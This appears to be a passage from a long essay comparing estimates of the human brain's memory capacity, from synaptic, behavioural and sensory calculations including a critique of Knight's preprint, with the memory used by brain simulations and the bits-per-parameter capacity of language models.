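By the same reasoning, if an astrocyte covers a million synapses and each of its processes is coupled to every other, there are a million couplings per synapse. At one bit each, the whole brain would hold about 2 to 3 × 10^20 bits, more than 100,000 times the estimate from synaptic strengths. But each astrocyte would then need a trillion couplings, each adjustable without disturbing the rest. Calcium that simply spreads through the cell would affect nearby processes more than distant ones, and it is hard to see how learning could then set each coupling separately. Kozachkov and colleagues say that future experiments will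 have to determine whether such detailed communication is possible.

They cite experiments showing that astrocytes are necessary for forming and recalling long-term memories. Astrocytes could be necessary without storing the memories, just as a blood supply is. They propose testing the model by blocking the movement of calcium inside astrocytes, which should seriously impair recall if the model is right. Impaired recall would not settle whether astrocytes store memories, because the blockage might disturb recall in some other way. The N³ capacity is a result about a model, and the claim that real astrocytes have the necessary couplings is a conjecture.

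### Molecules inside neurons

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel argues that much of memory is not stored in synapses. Animals remember quantities, such as the distance to the nest or the delay between a signal and the arrival of food. Gallistel thinks the brain must store these as numbers it can later use in calculations, and that a synaptic strength is unsuitable because it blends the effects of many experiences. He suggests that molecules inside neurons, possibly RNA, store the numbers.

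Such molecules could hold a lot of information. Each unit of an RNA strand is one of four kinds, so it can carry two bits. A strand of 1,000 units could therefore carry 2,000 bits, more than 400 times the highest estimate for a synapse.

The best-known evidence for memory storage within single cells comes from experiments on ferrets at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers trained individual cells in the cerebellum by stimulating their inputs directly, and the cells learned to pause their firing after the delay used in training. The input did not provide the timing, so something within the cell may have stored the interval. The experiments did not identify a molecule that stores it or show that a cell can store more than a few intervals.

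A molecular memory would also need a way to last. Zhuravlev (2025) reports in *Neuronal Actin Remodeling and Its Role in Higher Nervous Activity* that most of the actin in a spine turns over in about 44 seconds, even though many spines last for more than a year. A spine can keep its size while its molecules are replaced, but information stored in one molecule's sequence is lost with that molecule unless the cell copies it first. DNA is stable enough, but nobody has found a mechanism by which neurons write experiences into its sequence and read them back. Gallistel's proposal is therefore a conjecture, and there is no measured capacity to add to the total.

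### Figures of up to 10^21 bits

Some published estimates are much larger than 188 terabytes. Zhuravlev writes that researchers have estimated the brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^17 bits, or even 10^20 to 10^21, but does not explain how they arrived at the higher numbers. If synapses alone stored 10^21 bits, each would need to hold three to six million bits.

One way to reach a figure of this size is to count everything that enters the brain and assume that it all stays there. The mathematician John von Neumann did this in *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). He assumed that the brain had 10^10 nerve cells, that each took in 14 bits per second, and that a life lasted about 2 × 10^9 seconds, or roughly 60 years. If people never truly forget anything, the total is

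10^10 × 14 × 2 × 10^9 = 2.8 × 10^20 bits.

Von Neumann's calculation estimates how much information might pass through the brain. It measures storage only if the brain keeps all of that information and none of it is redundant. But neighbouring nerve cells often carry nearly the same signal, and what people see at one moment is mostly what they saw a moment before. Testing whether people keep every impression requires behavioural experiments. His figure for storage is a conjecture that no anatomical measurement supports.

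Another way to estimate the brain's storage is to apply the theory of attractor networks to the whole brain. Zhuravlev cites a model in which the number of memories grows roughly as the square of the number of neurons. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, which squared is 7.4 × 10^21. The square appears in such models because they connect every neuron to every other, as the networks of Dubreuil and colleagues do, but connecting the brain's neurons this way would take more than 20 million times as many synapses as it has. At one bit for each existing synapse, the same theory gives only 23 to 40 terabytes.

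Molecular storage could in principle reach 10^21 bits. The DNA in a human cell has about 6.4 billion base pairs, or 12.8 billion bits at two bits each, so 86 billion neurons contain about 1.1 × 10^21 bits of DNA sequence. But nearly all of it is the same in every cell and was there before the person learned anything. To use that capacity for memory, each neuron would have to rewrite the equivalent of its entire genome with information that no other neuron held.

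## Behavioural estimates of what people perceive and remember

Anatomy shows how much information the brain's synapses could hold, but not how much people have learned. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the amount learned from experiments on learning and forgetting. His estimates came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The lowest estimate of what the synapses could hold, 43 terabytes, is about 340,000 times as large.

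### Two bits per second

Landauer worked at Bell Communications Research, a telephone-industry laboratory, and analysed memory as if it were a telephone line from the past. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how he used experiments by himself and others:

1. People read text, look at pictures, or listen to words, sentences, nonsense syllables or short pieces of music.
2. Minutes or days later, they take a test. Many of the tests are true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory can improve the score.
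3. Often a second group takes the same test without having seen the material. The difference between the two groups' scores shows how much the first group remembered, since people can guess some of the answers.
4. Dividing the amount remembered by the time spent studying gives a rate in bits per second.

For example, suppose readers of a text answer 80 per cent of true-or-false questions about it correctly, and non-readers answer 60 per cent correctly. By Shannon's theory, the readers still lack about 0.72 bits of information per question and the non-readers about 0.97, so the text supplied about 0.25 bits per question.

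According to Merkle, people remembered very nearly two bits per second whatever the material was. An 80-year life contains about 1.7 × 10^9 waking seconds, at 16 hours a day. Someone who learned at this rate throughout those seconds and forgot nothing would store 3.4 × 10^9 bits, or about 420 megabytes.

Landauer also accounted for the rate of forgetting. If someone learns r bits a year and loses a fraction f of their stored information each year, their memory levels off at about r/f bits. Two bits per second is about 42 million bits a year. If people lost half of what they knew every 20 years (a figure chosen only for illustration), f would be about 3.5 per cent. Their memory would then level off at 1.2 × 10^9 bits, about a third of the total without forgetting.

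The estimates cluster near 10^9 partly because a lifetime has between one and two billion waking seconds, so any rate near one or two bits per second gives a total of a few billion bits at most. The similar rates for words, pictures and music are evidence, but the lifetime totals all depend on the untested assumption that people learn as fast all day as they do in a laboratory. People probably learn more slowly during routine tasks, such as washing dishes, than when they are asked to study something. Merkle thought the estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

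Merkle points out that Landauer also did not measure how many bits people learn when they learn to ride a bicycle, or the size of working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. Skills can last a long time. One man practised finding a target in displays of objects over about 70 sessions, and when he retrained 22 years later, he still had much of the speed he had gained. A true-or-false test about the objects would not have measured this skill.

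### What picture tests measure

Recognition experiments show more precisely how to convert a test score into bits. The psychologist Standing describes an experiment that he, Conezio and Haber published in 1970, in which people saw 2,560 photographs once each, for 5 or 10 seconds. They then saw pairs, one old and one new, and identified the old one about 90 per cent of the time.

As Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, explain, Landauer converted scores like this into bits by imagining that memory stores a random code for each picture. If the codes are b bits long and a person has seen n pictures, the chance that a new picture has the same code as one of the old ones is

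1 − (1 − 2^−b)^n.

When this happens, both pictures in the pair seem familiar and the person has to guess. Half of these guesses are wrong, so an error rate of 10 per cent means it happens 20 per cent of the time. With n = 2,560, this gives b ≈ 13.5 bits. At 5 or 10 seconds per picture, people learned 1.4 to 2.7 bits per second, which is close to Landauer's rate.

Mollica and Piantadosi report that Brady and colleagues later used the same technique in a large experiment and estimated that memory could encode 2^13.8, or about 14,000, distinct items. Another team estimated 2^10.43, or about 1,400, for children aged four and six. These figures are the number of different codes that would explain the scores, not the number of pictures a person can remember. They correspond to 13.8 and 10.4 bits per picture.

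All 2,560 codes would take up about 4 kilobytes. The test requires less than that, because the person only has to know whether a picture is one of the old ones. A Bloom filter, a data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, could match the 90 per cent score with about 3.3 bits per picture.

People probably remember more than the test requires. Someone who recognises a photograph of a beach may also remember that the umbrella was red, but they don't need that detail to choose it over a photograph of a kitchen. Harder tests, with pairs that differ only in small details, can detect more of what people know. A recognition score is therefore better evidence of a lower limit on what people have learned than of an upper limit.

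### The criticism of Landauer and his reply

Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) criticised Landauer's work. Landauer called his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988), a distinction that people often miss when they quote his figure. Measuring what people have learned does not tell us the most they could learn, just as finding 3 gigabytes of photographs on a phone does not tell us how much the phone can store.

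Nobody seems to have found the maximum a person can remember. Mollica and Piantadosi say that, as far as they know, researchers have not established an upper bound on how many words a person could learn. Landauer's 10^9 bits is therefore an estimate of functional capacity, not of the point at which a brain would be full.

It also does not follow from Landauer's figure that a machine with 125 megabytes could do what people do. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more hardware capacity than they need to store the information. If he was right, a machine might need a lot of spare memory too. Merkle was more optimistic, and thought Landauer's result suggested that engineers could build a device with human abilities using little more hardware than they had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. That follows only if using knowledge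 takes little more memory than storing it.

### How much people learn about their language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much information an adult's knowledge of English contains. They took a child's initial uncertainty about the language and subtracted the uncertainty that remains after learning it. They describe this as a rough calculation that aims only for the right order of magnitude.

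| What the speaker knows | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
| How words sound | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| What words mean | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

The best guess is that a person learns about 1.6 megabytes of information in acquiring a language. Learning this much by the age of 18 would take about 1,900 bits a day. Landauer's rate of two bits per second gives about 115,000 bits over a 16-hour day, so a child could learn a language with less than 2 per cent of that amount.

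Almost all of the total comes from the meanings of words, which are the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi treat a meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space. Learning a word narrows its meaning from the whole space to that region, which they estimate takes about one bit per dimension. They assume an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, which gives 40,000 × 300 = 12 million bits.

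The formula for this step seems to be wrong by a factor of two. If a normal distribution's standard deviation shrinks from R to r, the uncertainty falls by log₂(R/r) bits per dimension, but the formula gives half that amount. Correcting this would raise the best guess to about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, which is still within the estimated range.

Their low estimate for meanings instead assumes that children already have all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which. There are 40,000! ways to pair them, and log₂(40,000!) is about 554,000 bits.

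The estimate for grammar is surprisingly small. A three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, as in "[Jill's sister] cried" and "Bill [met John]", so identifying the right grouping takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, or about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English. The total measures a speaker's knowledge of how words group together, and it depends on those sentences being a good sample.

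Landauer used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and calculated that the sound of each would take about 30 to 50 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi use a lower estimate of 10 bits, because words follow patterns and the number of bits in a piece of knowledge depends on what the learner already knows. They found that an average word takes 43 bits if the learner knows only how common each sound is, but 16 bits if the learner can also predict each sound from the three before it.

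Their total leaves out intonation, familiar sequences of words, individual speakers' accents, and knowledge of how to hold a conversation. It also leaves out most knowledge of the world, such as how to get around Paris, which a person may not know even if they know what the word "Paris" means.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated how fast people express information through their actions, based on how many different actions a person could carry out in a given time. Their estimate was about 10 bits per second, while streaming a high-definition video takes about 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024).

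One of their examples is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, which is about 10 keystrokes a second. A keyboard with 50 keys could in principle produce 5.6 bits per keystroke, or 56 bits per second. But Shannon estimated that English carries one bit of information per character, so the typist produces only about 10 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second, 80 years of 16-hour days give about 1.7 × 10^10 bits, or 2.1 gigabytes. This is an estimate of everything a person expresses in a lifetime, not of what they remember. People notice and remember things that never affect what they do. They also act on the same memory many times, as when someone gives their telephone number to a hundred people.

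The estimate leaves out some details of movement by design. Exactly when and how hard a finger hits a key is noise when copying a text, but it matters when playing the piano. The figure of one bit per character also assumes that whoever decodes the text knows English well enough to predict it.

Two gigabytes would therefore not be enough to specify a person's behaviour. A recording of one life shows what the person did in the situations they met, but a machine that behaved like the person would also need to respond sensibly to other situations. It could not store all those responses in advance, for the same reason that no real machine could store Block's table.

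### How much the tests could be missing

All these methods probably miss some of what people learn. But for the brain's functional capacity to match even a structural capacity of 43 terabytes, a person would have to retain about 200,000 bits in every waking second for 80 years. The tests detect two bits per second, so they would have to be missing 99.999 per cent of what people retain.

Behavioural estimates may leave out a large amount of information. Babies learn to see and to control their limbs, but tests on recently studied material don't measure how much information that takes, and nobody has a good estimate of it. If this information is what makes human capacity large, a defender of the quantity claim should be able to describe an ability that depends on it and give some idea of how many bits that ability requires.

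People may also have memories that they cannot retrieve, and a forgotten name can come back after the right reminder. This is a reason to use sensitive tests, but only weak evidence for von Neumann's assumption that people keep everything they experience. After looking at each of 2,560 photographs for at least five seconds, people failed to recognise about a fifth of them, correcting for guessing. A machine can match a person's behaviour without storing lost details that have no effect on anything the person can ever do.

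### Knight's calculation

Knight bases his argument on what people experience instead of what they can recall. In a 2025 preprint, he estimates how much sensory information a person could consciously distinguish in one moment, multiplies it by the number of moments in a life, and finds that the total is more than the brain can store.

He estimates each sense separately:

| Sense | Starting point | Bits per moment |
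|---|---|---|
| Sight | A high-definition video frame of 49,766,400 bits, compressed about 2,000-fold | 25,000 |
| Hearing | 25,600 bits of digital sound, compressed 80-fold | 320 |
| Smell | About a trillion distinguishable odours | 40 |
| Taste | About a million distinguishable tastes, with an allowance for smell | 40 |
| Touch | 15,000 places on the skin, with 10 bits each for pressure, temperature, pain and pleasure | 150,000 |

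These add up to 175,400 bits, which Knight rounds up to 200,000. He assumes 15 distinguishable moments per second for 24 hours a day over 100 years, or about 47.3 billion moments. The total is

200,000 × 47.3 billion ≈ 9.46 × 10^15 bits,

or about 1.2 petabytes. For the brain's capacity, he multiplies 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives 2.8 × 10^15 bits. The experience of a lifetime would then require about 3.4 times as much information as the synapses can hold.

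Knight uses an example about wine to try to rule out the objection most people would raise, that the brain doesn't store every moment. Someone sipping red wine on a beach stays relaxed if their last sip was also red, but is surprised if it was white. The taste is the same in both cases but the experience is different, so the present experience depends on the past as well as on the present sensation. Knight extends this to a person's whole life. He says that if an experience depends in any way on n earlier moments and their order, specifying it takes n times as many bits as specifying one moment, even if the person remembers none of those moments.

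### Depending on the past without storing it

This is the main flaw in the argument, because a system's state can depend on its entire history without containing that history. For example, a parity counter has one bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever the counter receives a 1. After a million inputs, the bit shows whether the number of 1s was even or odd. Changing any one of those inputs would flip the bit, so the counter's state depends on all of them. By Knight's rule, specifying that state would take a million bits instead of one.

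Knight also says that the order of past moments matters, and it does not matter to a parity counter. But a machine with three states can depend on order as well. Suppose it reads the digits of a binary number from left to right and keeps track of the remainder when the number so far is divided by 3. At each digit, it applies the rule

new remainder = (2 × old remainder + digit) mod 3.

Changing any single digit changes the final remainder. Changing the order of the digits can change it too, since 10 is two in binary and 01 is one. The machine needs only two bits of memory, even to read a billion digits.

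The number of bits needed to specify a system's present state depends on how many states it could be in now, not on how many histories could have led there. In the wine example, two histories lead to two experiences, so one additional bit is enough to distinguish "surprised" from "not surprised", and the brain does not need a complete record of the previous sip.

Knight's total would follow if every possible sensory history left a person in a different conscious state, but nothing in the wine example supports this. If it were true, a sock pressing slightly harder on your ankle for a fifteenth of a second thirty years ago would have made your experience now noticeably different, and so would every combination of such changes.

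Knight's argument starts from the premise that people need different brain states for experiences they can tell apart. This premise does not require the brain to represent a past moment's influence if that influence is too small to make a noticeable difference, although Knight says that even a minuscule dependence on the past is enough.

Knight compares conscious experience to the last scene of a film, whose effect on the audience depends on every earlier scene. The comparison better supports the opposite view, because viewers carry forward a summary of the film, which a computer can also do. They need to remember who betrayed whom and perhaps how an earlier scene felt, but two viewers whose copies differ by one leaf on a background tree will understand the ending in the same way. Knight also contrasts his view with computational models in which a mental state depends only on the current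 input and some fixed parameters. But even a finite-state machine's next state depends on its current state as well as its input.

There does not seem to be a published reply to Knight's preprint.

### How sensitive the numbers are

Even if the brain did have to store every moment, the comparison would depend heavily on the inputs. Knight compressed sight and hearing but not touch, which supplies 150,000 of the 175,400 bits. Touch is surely compressible too, because neighbouring patches of skin usually feel similar and the pressure of a chair hardly changes from one moment to the next. Compressing it tenfold would bring the lifetime total below his figure for the synapses.

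Knight divides video and sound into 30 frames per second but counts only 15 moments per second, so each moment should contain up to twice as much sight and sound. Correcting this inconsistency works in his favour. He also counts the hours people spend asleep. The table makes these changes one after another.

| Change, added to those above it | Bits per moment | Lifetime total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
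| Knight's own figures | 200,000 | 9.5 × 10^15 |
| Do not round up the sum | 175,400 | 8.3 × 10^15 |
| Reduce touch tenfold | 40,400 | 1.9 × 10^15 |
| Double sight and hearing | 65,720 | 3.1 × 10^15 |
| Count only 16 hours a day | 65,720 | 2.1 × 10^15 |
| Count 80 years instead of 100 | 65,720 | 1.7 × 10^15 |

The total falls below 2.8 × 10^15, rises above it and falls below it again. Reasonable changes to the parameters can remove the gap, although Knight writes that it is too large to be "merely a matter of parametric refinement".

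His synapse figure is also uncertain, but the likely corrections help him. He applies 7,000 synapses per neuron, a figure for pyramidal cells in the cortex, to all 86 billion neurons, but 69 billion of those are in the cerebellum, where most neurons receive only a few connections. This gives 6 × 10^14 synapses, about two to three times the anatomical estimates. Compared with the anatomical range of 43 to 188 terabytes, Knight's original total would be 6 to 28 times too large. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* assumes 10^15 synapses and allows about one usable bit for each after accounting for redundancy. Compared with the resulting total of roughly 10^15 bits, Knight's original total would be about nine times too large.

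Storing a lifetime of sensation would require between 0.6 and 28 times the capacity of the synapses, depending on which figures we choose. This ratio is too uncertain to establish that the brain is not a digital computer, even if the argument about history were sound.

Knight also misquotes Landauer. He says his own calculations of the brain's capacity agree with Landauer's independent estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 bits, and he dates Landauer's paper to 2001. But the volume and page numbers he gives are those of the 1986 paper, which estimated about 10^9 bits, so the figure he attributes to Landauer is 10,000 to 100,000 times too large.

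The correct figure, 9.46 × 10^15 bits, makes his gap look much wider, because it is more than nine million times what Landauer thought people remember. But it also makes the premise of the calculation harder to believe, because Knight's figures imply that people receive about three million bits of distinguishable sensation every second, and Landauer found that they keep about two bits a second. The natural explanation is that the brain discards nearly everything it senses.

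### What would follow if Knight were right

Knight himself does not claim that his result has only one explanation. He gives three possibilities:

1. The brain does not produce all of consciousness.
2. The brain processes information in some non-classical way, perhaps using quantum mechanics.
3. Current estimates of the brain's capacity are badly wrong.

The third possibility undermines the title of his paper, *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*. If synapses or other parts of the brain hold four times as much as he assumes, the gap disappears, and the brain could be a digital computer with more memory. He limits his conclusion to the brain "as currently understood", but this greatly weakens the claim that the brain cannot be a digital computer.

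The second possibility, a quantum brain, would not obviously help with storage. The mathematician Alexander Holevo proved that a memory of n quantum bits can reliably return at most n ordinary bits. A quantum brain might process information in ways that a classical computer could not match efficiently, but it could not reliably return more bits of sensory records than it has quantum bits.

The first possibility would be a serious problem for reproducing conscious experience in a machine. It would matter less for matching human behaviour, because Knight's calculation is about what people experience, and he does not identify any task that a machine could not perform. Even his full total is a finite number of bits, so whether a computer could hold it depends on its hardware.

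## Memory use in brain simulations and AI models

Knight's total for a lifetime of experience, 9.46 × 10^15 bits, is about 1.2 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes), which would fit on forty 30-terabyte hard drives. Some supercomputers could also hold it in working memory, which processors can read much faster than disks. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the working memory of the supercomputer El Capitan at over 5.4 petabytes, more than four times Knight's total. Colossus, a cluster that the company xAI built to train AI models, began with 100,000 processors, and xAI planned to roughly double that. At 80 gigabytes each, 200,000 processors would hold 16 petabytes, or 13 times Knight's total.

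The anatomical estimates are much lower, at 43 to 188 terabytes. The largest AI processor that Zanichelli and colleagues mention has 288 gigabytes of memory, so between 150 and 650 of them could hold that much data. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* gives an older, lower estimate of the brain's storage, 10 to 100 terabytes.

Computers passed this point quite recently. In 2004, the Japanese supercomputer Earth Simulator had 10 terabytes of working memory, less than a quarter of the lowest anatomical estimate. At that time, a brain could probably hold more than a leading supercomputer's working memory. El Capitan has 540 times as much working memory as Earth Simulator had.

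A digital copy of a brain might need more memory than the brain's own synapses provide, because a computer has to store information that is built into the brain's physical structure.

### What a simulated synapse takes up

Most large simulations use a very simple model of a nerve cell, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its voltage V follows the equation

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI,

where I is the incoming current, V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ and R are constants. Input pushes the voltage up, and it then drains back toward its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to its synapses and the voltage resets. The computer has to remember little more than V for each neuron. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, so they take up nearly all the memory.

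Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, built networks of this kind on GPUs, the processors that also run most AI models. Their largest network had 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 GPUs. Each GPU held 2.53 billion synapses in 64 gigabytes of memory, which is at most 25 bytes per synapse. They also ran networks with 50% more synapses per GPU, which lowers the maximum to 17 bytes.

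At 17 to 25 bytes per synapse, simulating a human brain would take roughly 3 to 8 petabytes of memory. The El Capitan supercomputer might not have enough, but a cluster with 16 petabytes would.

Twenty-five bytes is 200 bits, while the highest anatomical estimate is 4.7 bits per synapse. Part of the difference arises because the anatomical estimate covers only a synapse's strength, whereas a simulator must also record which neuron the synapse leads to. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Another part is unnecessary precision. *Prominent characteristics of recurrent neuronal networks are robust against low synaptic weight resolution* (2021) reports that NEST, the program on which Golosio and colleagues based their simulator, stores network parameters as 64-bit numbers. As the paper's title indicates, the main features of a network's behaviour can survive much coarser values.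 Using 37 bits for each synapse's destination and 5 for its strength would reduce the memory needed for a whole brain to between 0.9 and 1.7 petabytes.

Some simulations use even less memory. The Digital Twin Brain, a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. That is 224 terabytes in total, or less than 5 bytes per synapse. Golosio and colleagues point out that the model does not store information about individual synapses. Another simulator, GeNN, generates connections as needed instead of storing them.

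This works well for random networks, because a short rule and a starting number can reproduce the connections exactly every time. It would not work for a particular person's brain, whose connections depend on that person's experiences. A simulation can therefore have as many synapses as a brain but contain far less information.

### How large the simulations are

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Processors or nodes | Synapses on each |
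|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 82,944 | 65 million |
| Digital Twin Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 | 3.4 billion |
| Macaque visual cortex | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 | 760 million |
| Random network | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 | 2.5 billion |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 | 180,000 |

The K computer, a now-retired Japanese supercomputer, is the oldest machine in the table. NEST had also reached about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses in benchmark runs on ordinary processors.

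The simulations are slower than real brains. The K computer took nearly ten minutes to simulate one second of the cerebellum. For each simulated second, the Digital Twin Brain took between 65 and 119 seconds, depending on how often its neurons fired, and the macaque network took about 15 seconds. These delays are not evidence of a storage limit, because the simulations had enough memory to finish.

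Golosio and colleagues projected that an even larger network, with the 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections of the human cerebral cortex, could run on the European supercomputer JUPITER. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says that researchers demonstrated this. To estimate memory use on machines they could not book in full, Golosio and colleagues had four processors each build their share of a much larger network, as if thousands of others were building the rest, and measured how much memory this took. This is a reasonable way to predict whether a network will fit in memory, but the four processors never simulated any activity.

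Even 100 trillion synapses is only a third to a half of the number in a whole brain. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator at the same scale on another supercomputer, LineShine. If about a third of the synapses already fit, somewhat larger machines could hold all of them.

None of these simulations thinks like a person, mainly for lack of data. Nobody has mapped the connections of a whole human brain, so the builders of the Digital Twin Brain used brain scans to estimate the number of neurons in each 3-millimetre-wide block of tissue and how likely the blocks are to be connected. They then adjusted the simulation until its activity resembled that of a real brain in a scanner. It is still far from reproducing a mind, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that it could predict how people rated emotional images with a correlation of 0.655, which accounts for about 43 per cent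 of the variation in the ratings.

### How much detail an emulation needs

Zanichelli and colleagues use an example to show why a behavioural match and an emulation need different amounts of information. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentioned, it would probably give an invented answer. An emulation would have the memory or be able to report that it had none, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it.

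An emulation therefore has to include the physical details that produce a person's behaviour, and nobody knows which ones those are. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the memory needed for two levels of detail. The first uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The second divides each neuron into five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and lets synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. For a mouse, the estimates are 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron, or 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. At the same rate, 86 billion human neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

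Both levels leave out the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so these emulations could not form new memories. They also leave out hormones, other slow chemical signals and astrocytes. Some researchers think each simulated neuron needs hundreds of compartments.

The mouse simulation on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, used more detailed neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* (2025) describes them as having many compartments, arranged in the branching shapes of real cells. Each Fugaku node simulated about 62 of these neurons, while each GPU in the Digital Twin Brain simulated about six million simple ones. At 62 neurons per node, a human brain would need nearly 1.4 billion nodes, or almost 9,000 Fugakus. This shows that the amount of detail matters much more than the number of neurons,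 although it is not a measurement of memory, since researchers also spread a simulation over many nodes to make it faster.

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave storage requirements ranging from 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, depending on the level of detail. The lower figure is 625 terabytes, which many existing clusters could hold. The higher figure is about 260 billion times the working memory of the El Capitan supercomputer.

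The best remaining case for the quantity claim is that a faithful emulation might have to track individual molecules, which would take more memory than any computer that could be built in the foreseeable future. Simulating every atom in even a single neuron for a useful length of time already takes too much computation. But it seems unlikely that the brain depends on this much detail, because its molecules constantly move and are replaced while the person stays recognisably the same. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to settle the question by experiment, starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, whose whole nervous systems are small enough to map and record in detail. Even if emulation does need that much memory, this would not rule out an AI that matches human behaviour without emulating the brain.

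### Why brain scans take up so much more space

Some very large figures for "storing a brain" refer to the images that researchers use to map it. To see individual synapses, they cut the tissue into thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope. At a resolution of 10 nanometres and two bytes per point, images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Images of a mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes).

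Researchers have imaged about one cubic millimetre of human cortex this way. The images take up 1.4 petabytes, and software found about 150 million synapses in them. That is about 9 megabytes per synapse, while the size of a synapse carries at most 4.7 bits according to the anatomical estimates. Nearly all the data record details such as the exact shape of a membrane, which are unnecessary for modelling the network.

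The images also need to be stored only temporarily, because a laboratory could photograph one block of tissue, extract the neurons and synapses, and delete the images before moving on to the next block. Recent compression methods have reduced the size of such images by a factor of up to 128.

Human labour may be a bigger obstacle than storage. Software makes mistakes when it traces neurons through the slices, and experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million people a year of full-time work, though better software is already reducing the time needed.

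### How many bits a parameter stores

AI models store what they have learned in their parameters and do not need a map of anyone's brain. Researchers measure how much a parameter can store by training models on random data. Random data have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. A model can learn ordinary text partly by finding patterns, which makes it hard to measure how much of the text it has stored.

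For example, suppose we train a model on sequences of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. After training, we look at the probability p that the model gives to the whole sequence. Someone who had the model could record the sequence in log₂(1/p) bits, so the model has stored

704 − log₂(1/p) bits

of it. If the sequence now takes only 100 bits to record, the other 604 are in the model. We add up the bits stored for all the training sequences and repeat the experiment with more and more sequences. At some point the total stops growing because the model is full, and dividing that total by the number of parameters gives the capacity per parameter.

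In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that capacity, a model with a million parameters would be full after memorising about 5,100 of the sequences in the example. When the researchers trained models on a larger amount of ordinary text than they could memorise, the models began to generalise instead and memorised less of each text.

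Other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented facts and found that they stored about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but used random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. A model that learns random labels must also tell the examples apart, which may use some of its capacity.

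We can apply these figures to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model whose name gives its size, 405 billion parameters.

| What the model memorised in the experiment | Bits per parameter | Total for 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 182 gigabytes |
| Invented facts | 2 | 101 gigabytes |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 40 gigabytes |

These totals are rough. The largest model Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, so the first row relies on the rate staying the same for a model 270 times larger. The totals also measure capacity, and a model trained on ordinary text may not use all of it for memorising.

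By the highest figure, the model could hold about 1,500 times as much as Landauer's 125 megabytes, the functional estimate of what a person remembers. The structural estimates for the brain, 43 to 188 terabytes, are about 240 to 1,000 times the model's total. This second comparison understates the model's relative capacity, because it compares the 3.6 bits a parameter can reproduce with the 4.7 bits an anatomist could read from a synapse with a microscope. Engineers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, so the equivalent structural figure for the model is 810 gigabytes. The brain's structural capacity is 50 to 230 times that.

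A model would need roughly 100 to 400 trillion parameters to memorise as many bits as the anatomical estimates attribute to the brain. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up between 190 and 840 terabytes, well within the memory of El Capitan. Training such a model would be difficult for reasons other than lack of memory.

### Whether fewer bits mean weaker performance

A system with less storage than a brain can still outperform people at some tasks, which suggests that performance doesn't depend mainly on the number of stored bits. For example, a chess program that fits on a phone can beat any human player, although it stores a tiny fraction of what a brain does.

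The number of bits a model can store matters most for recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses this to estimate the undisclosed sizes of models by testing how many facts they can recall. It cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database.

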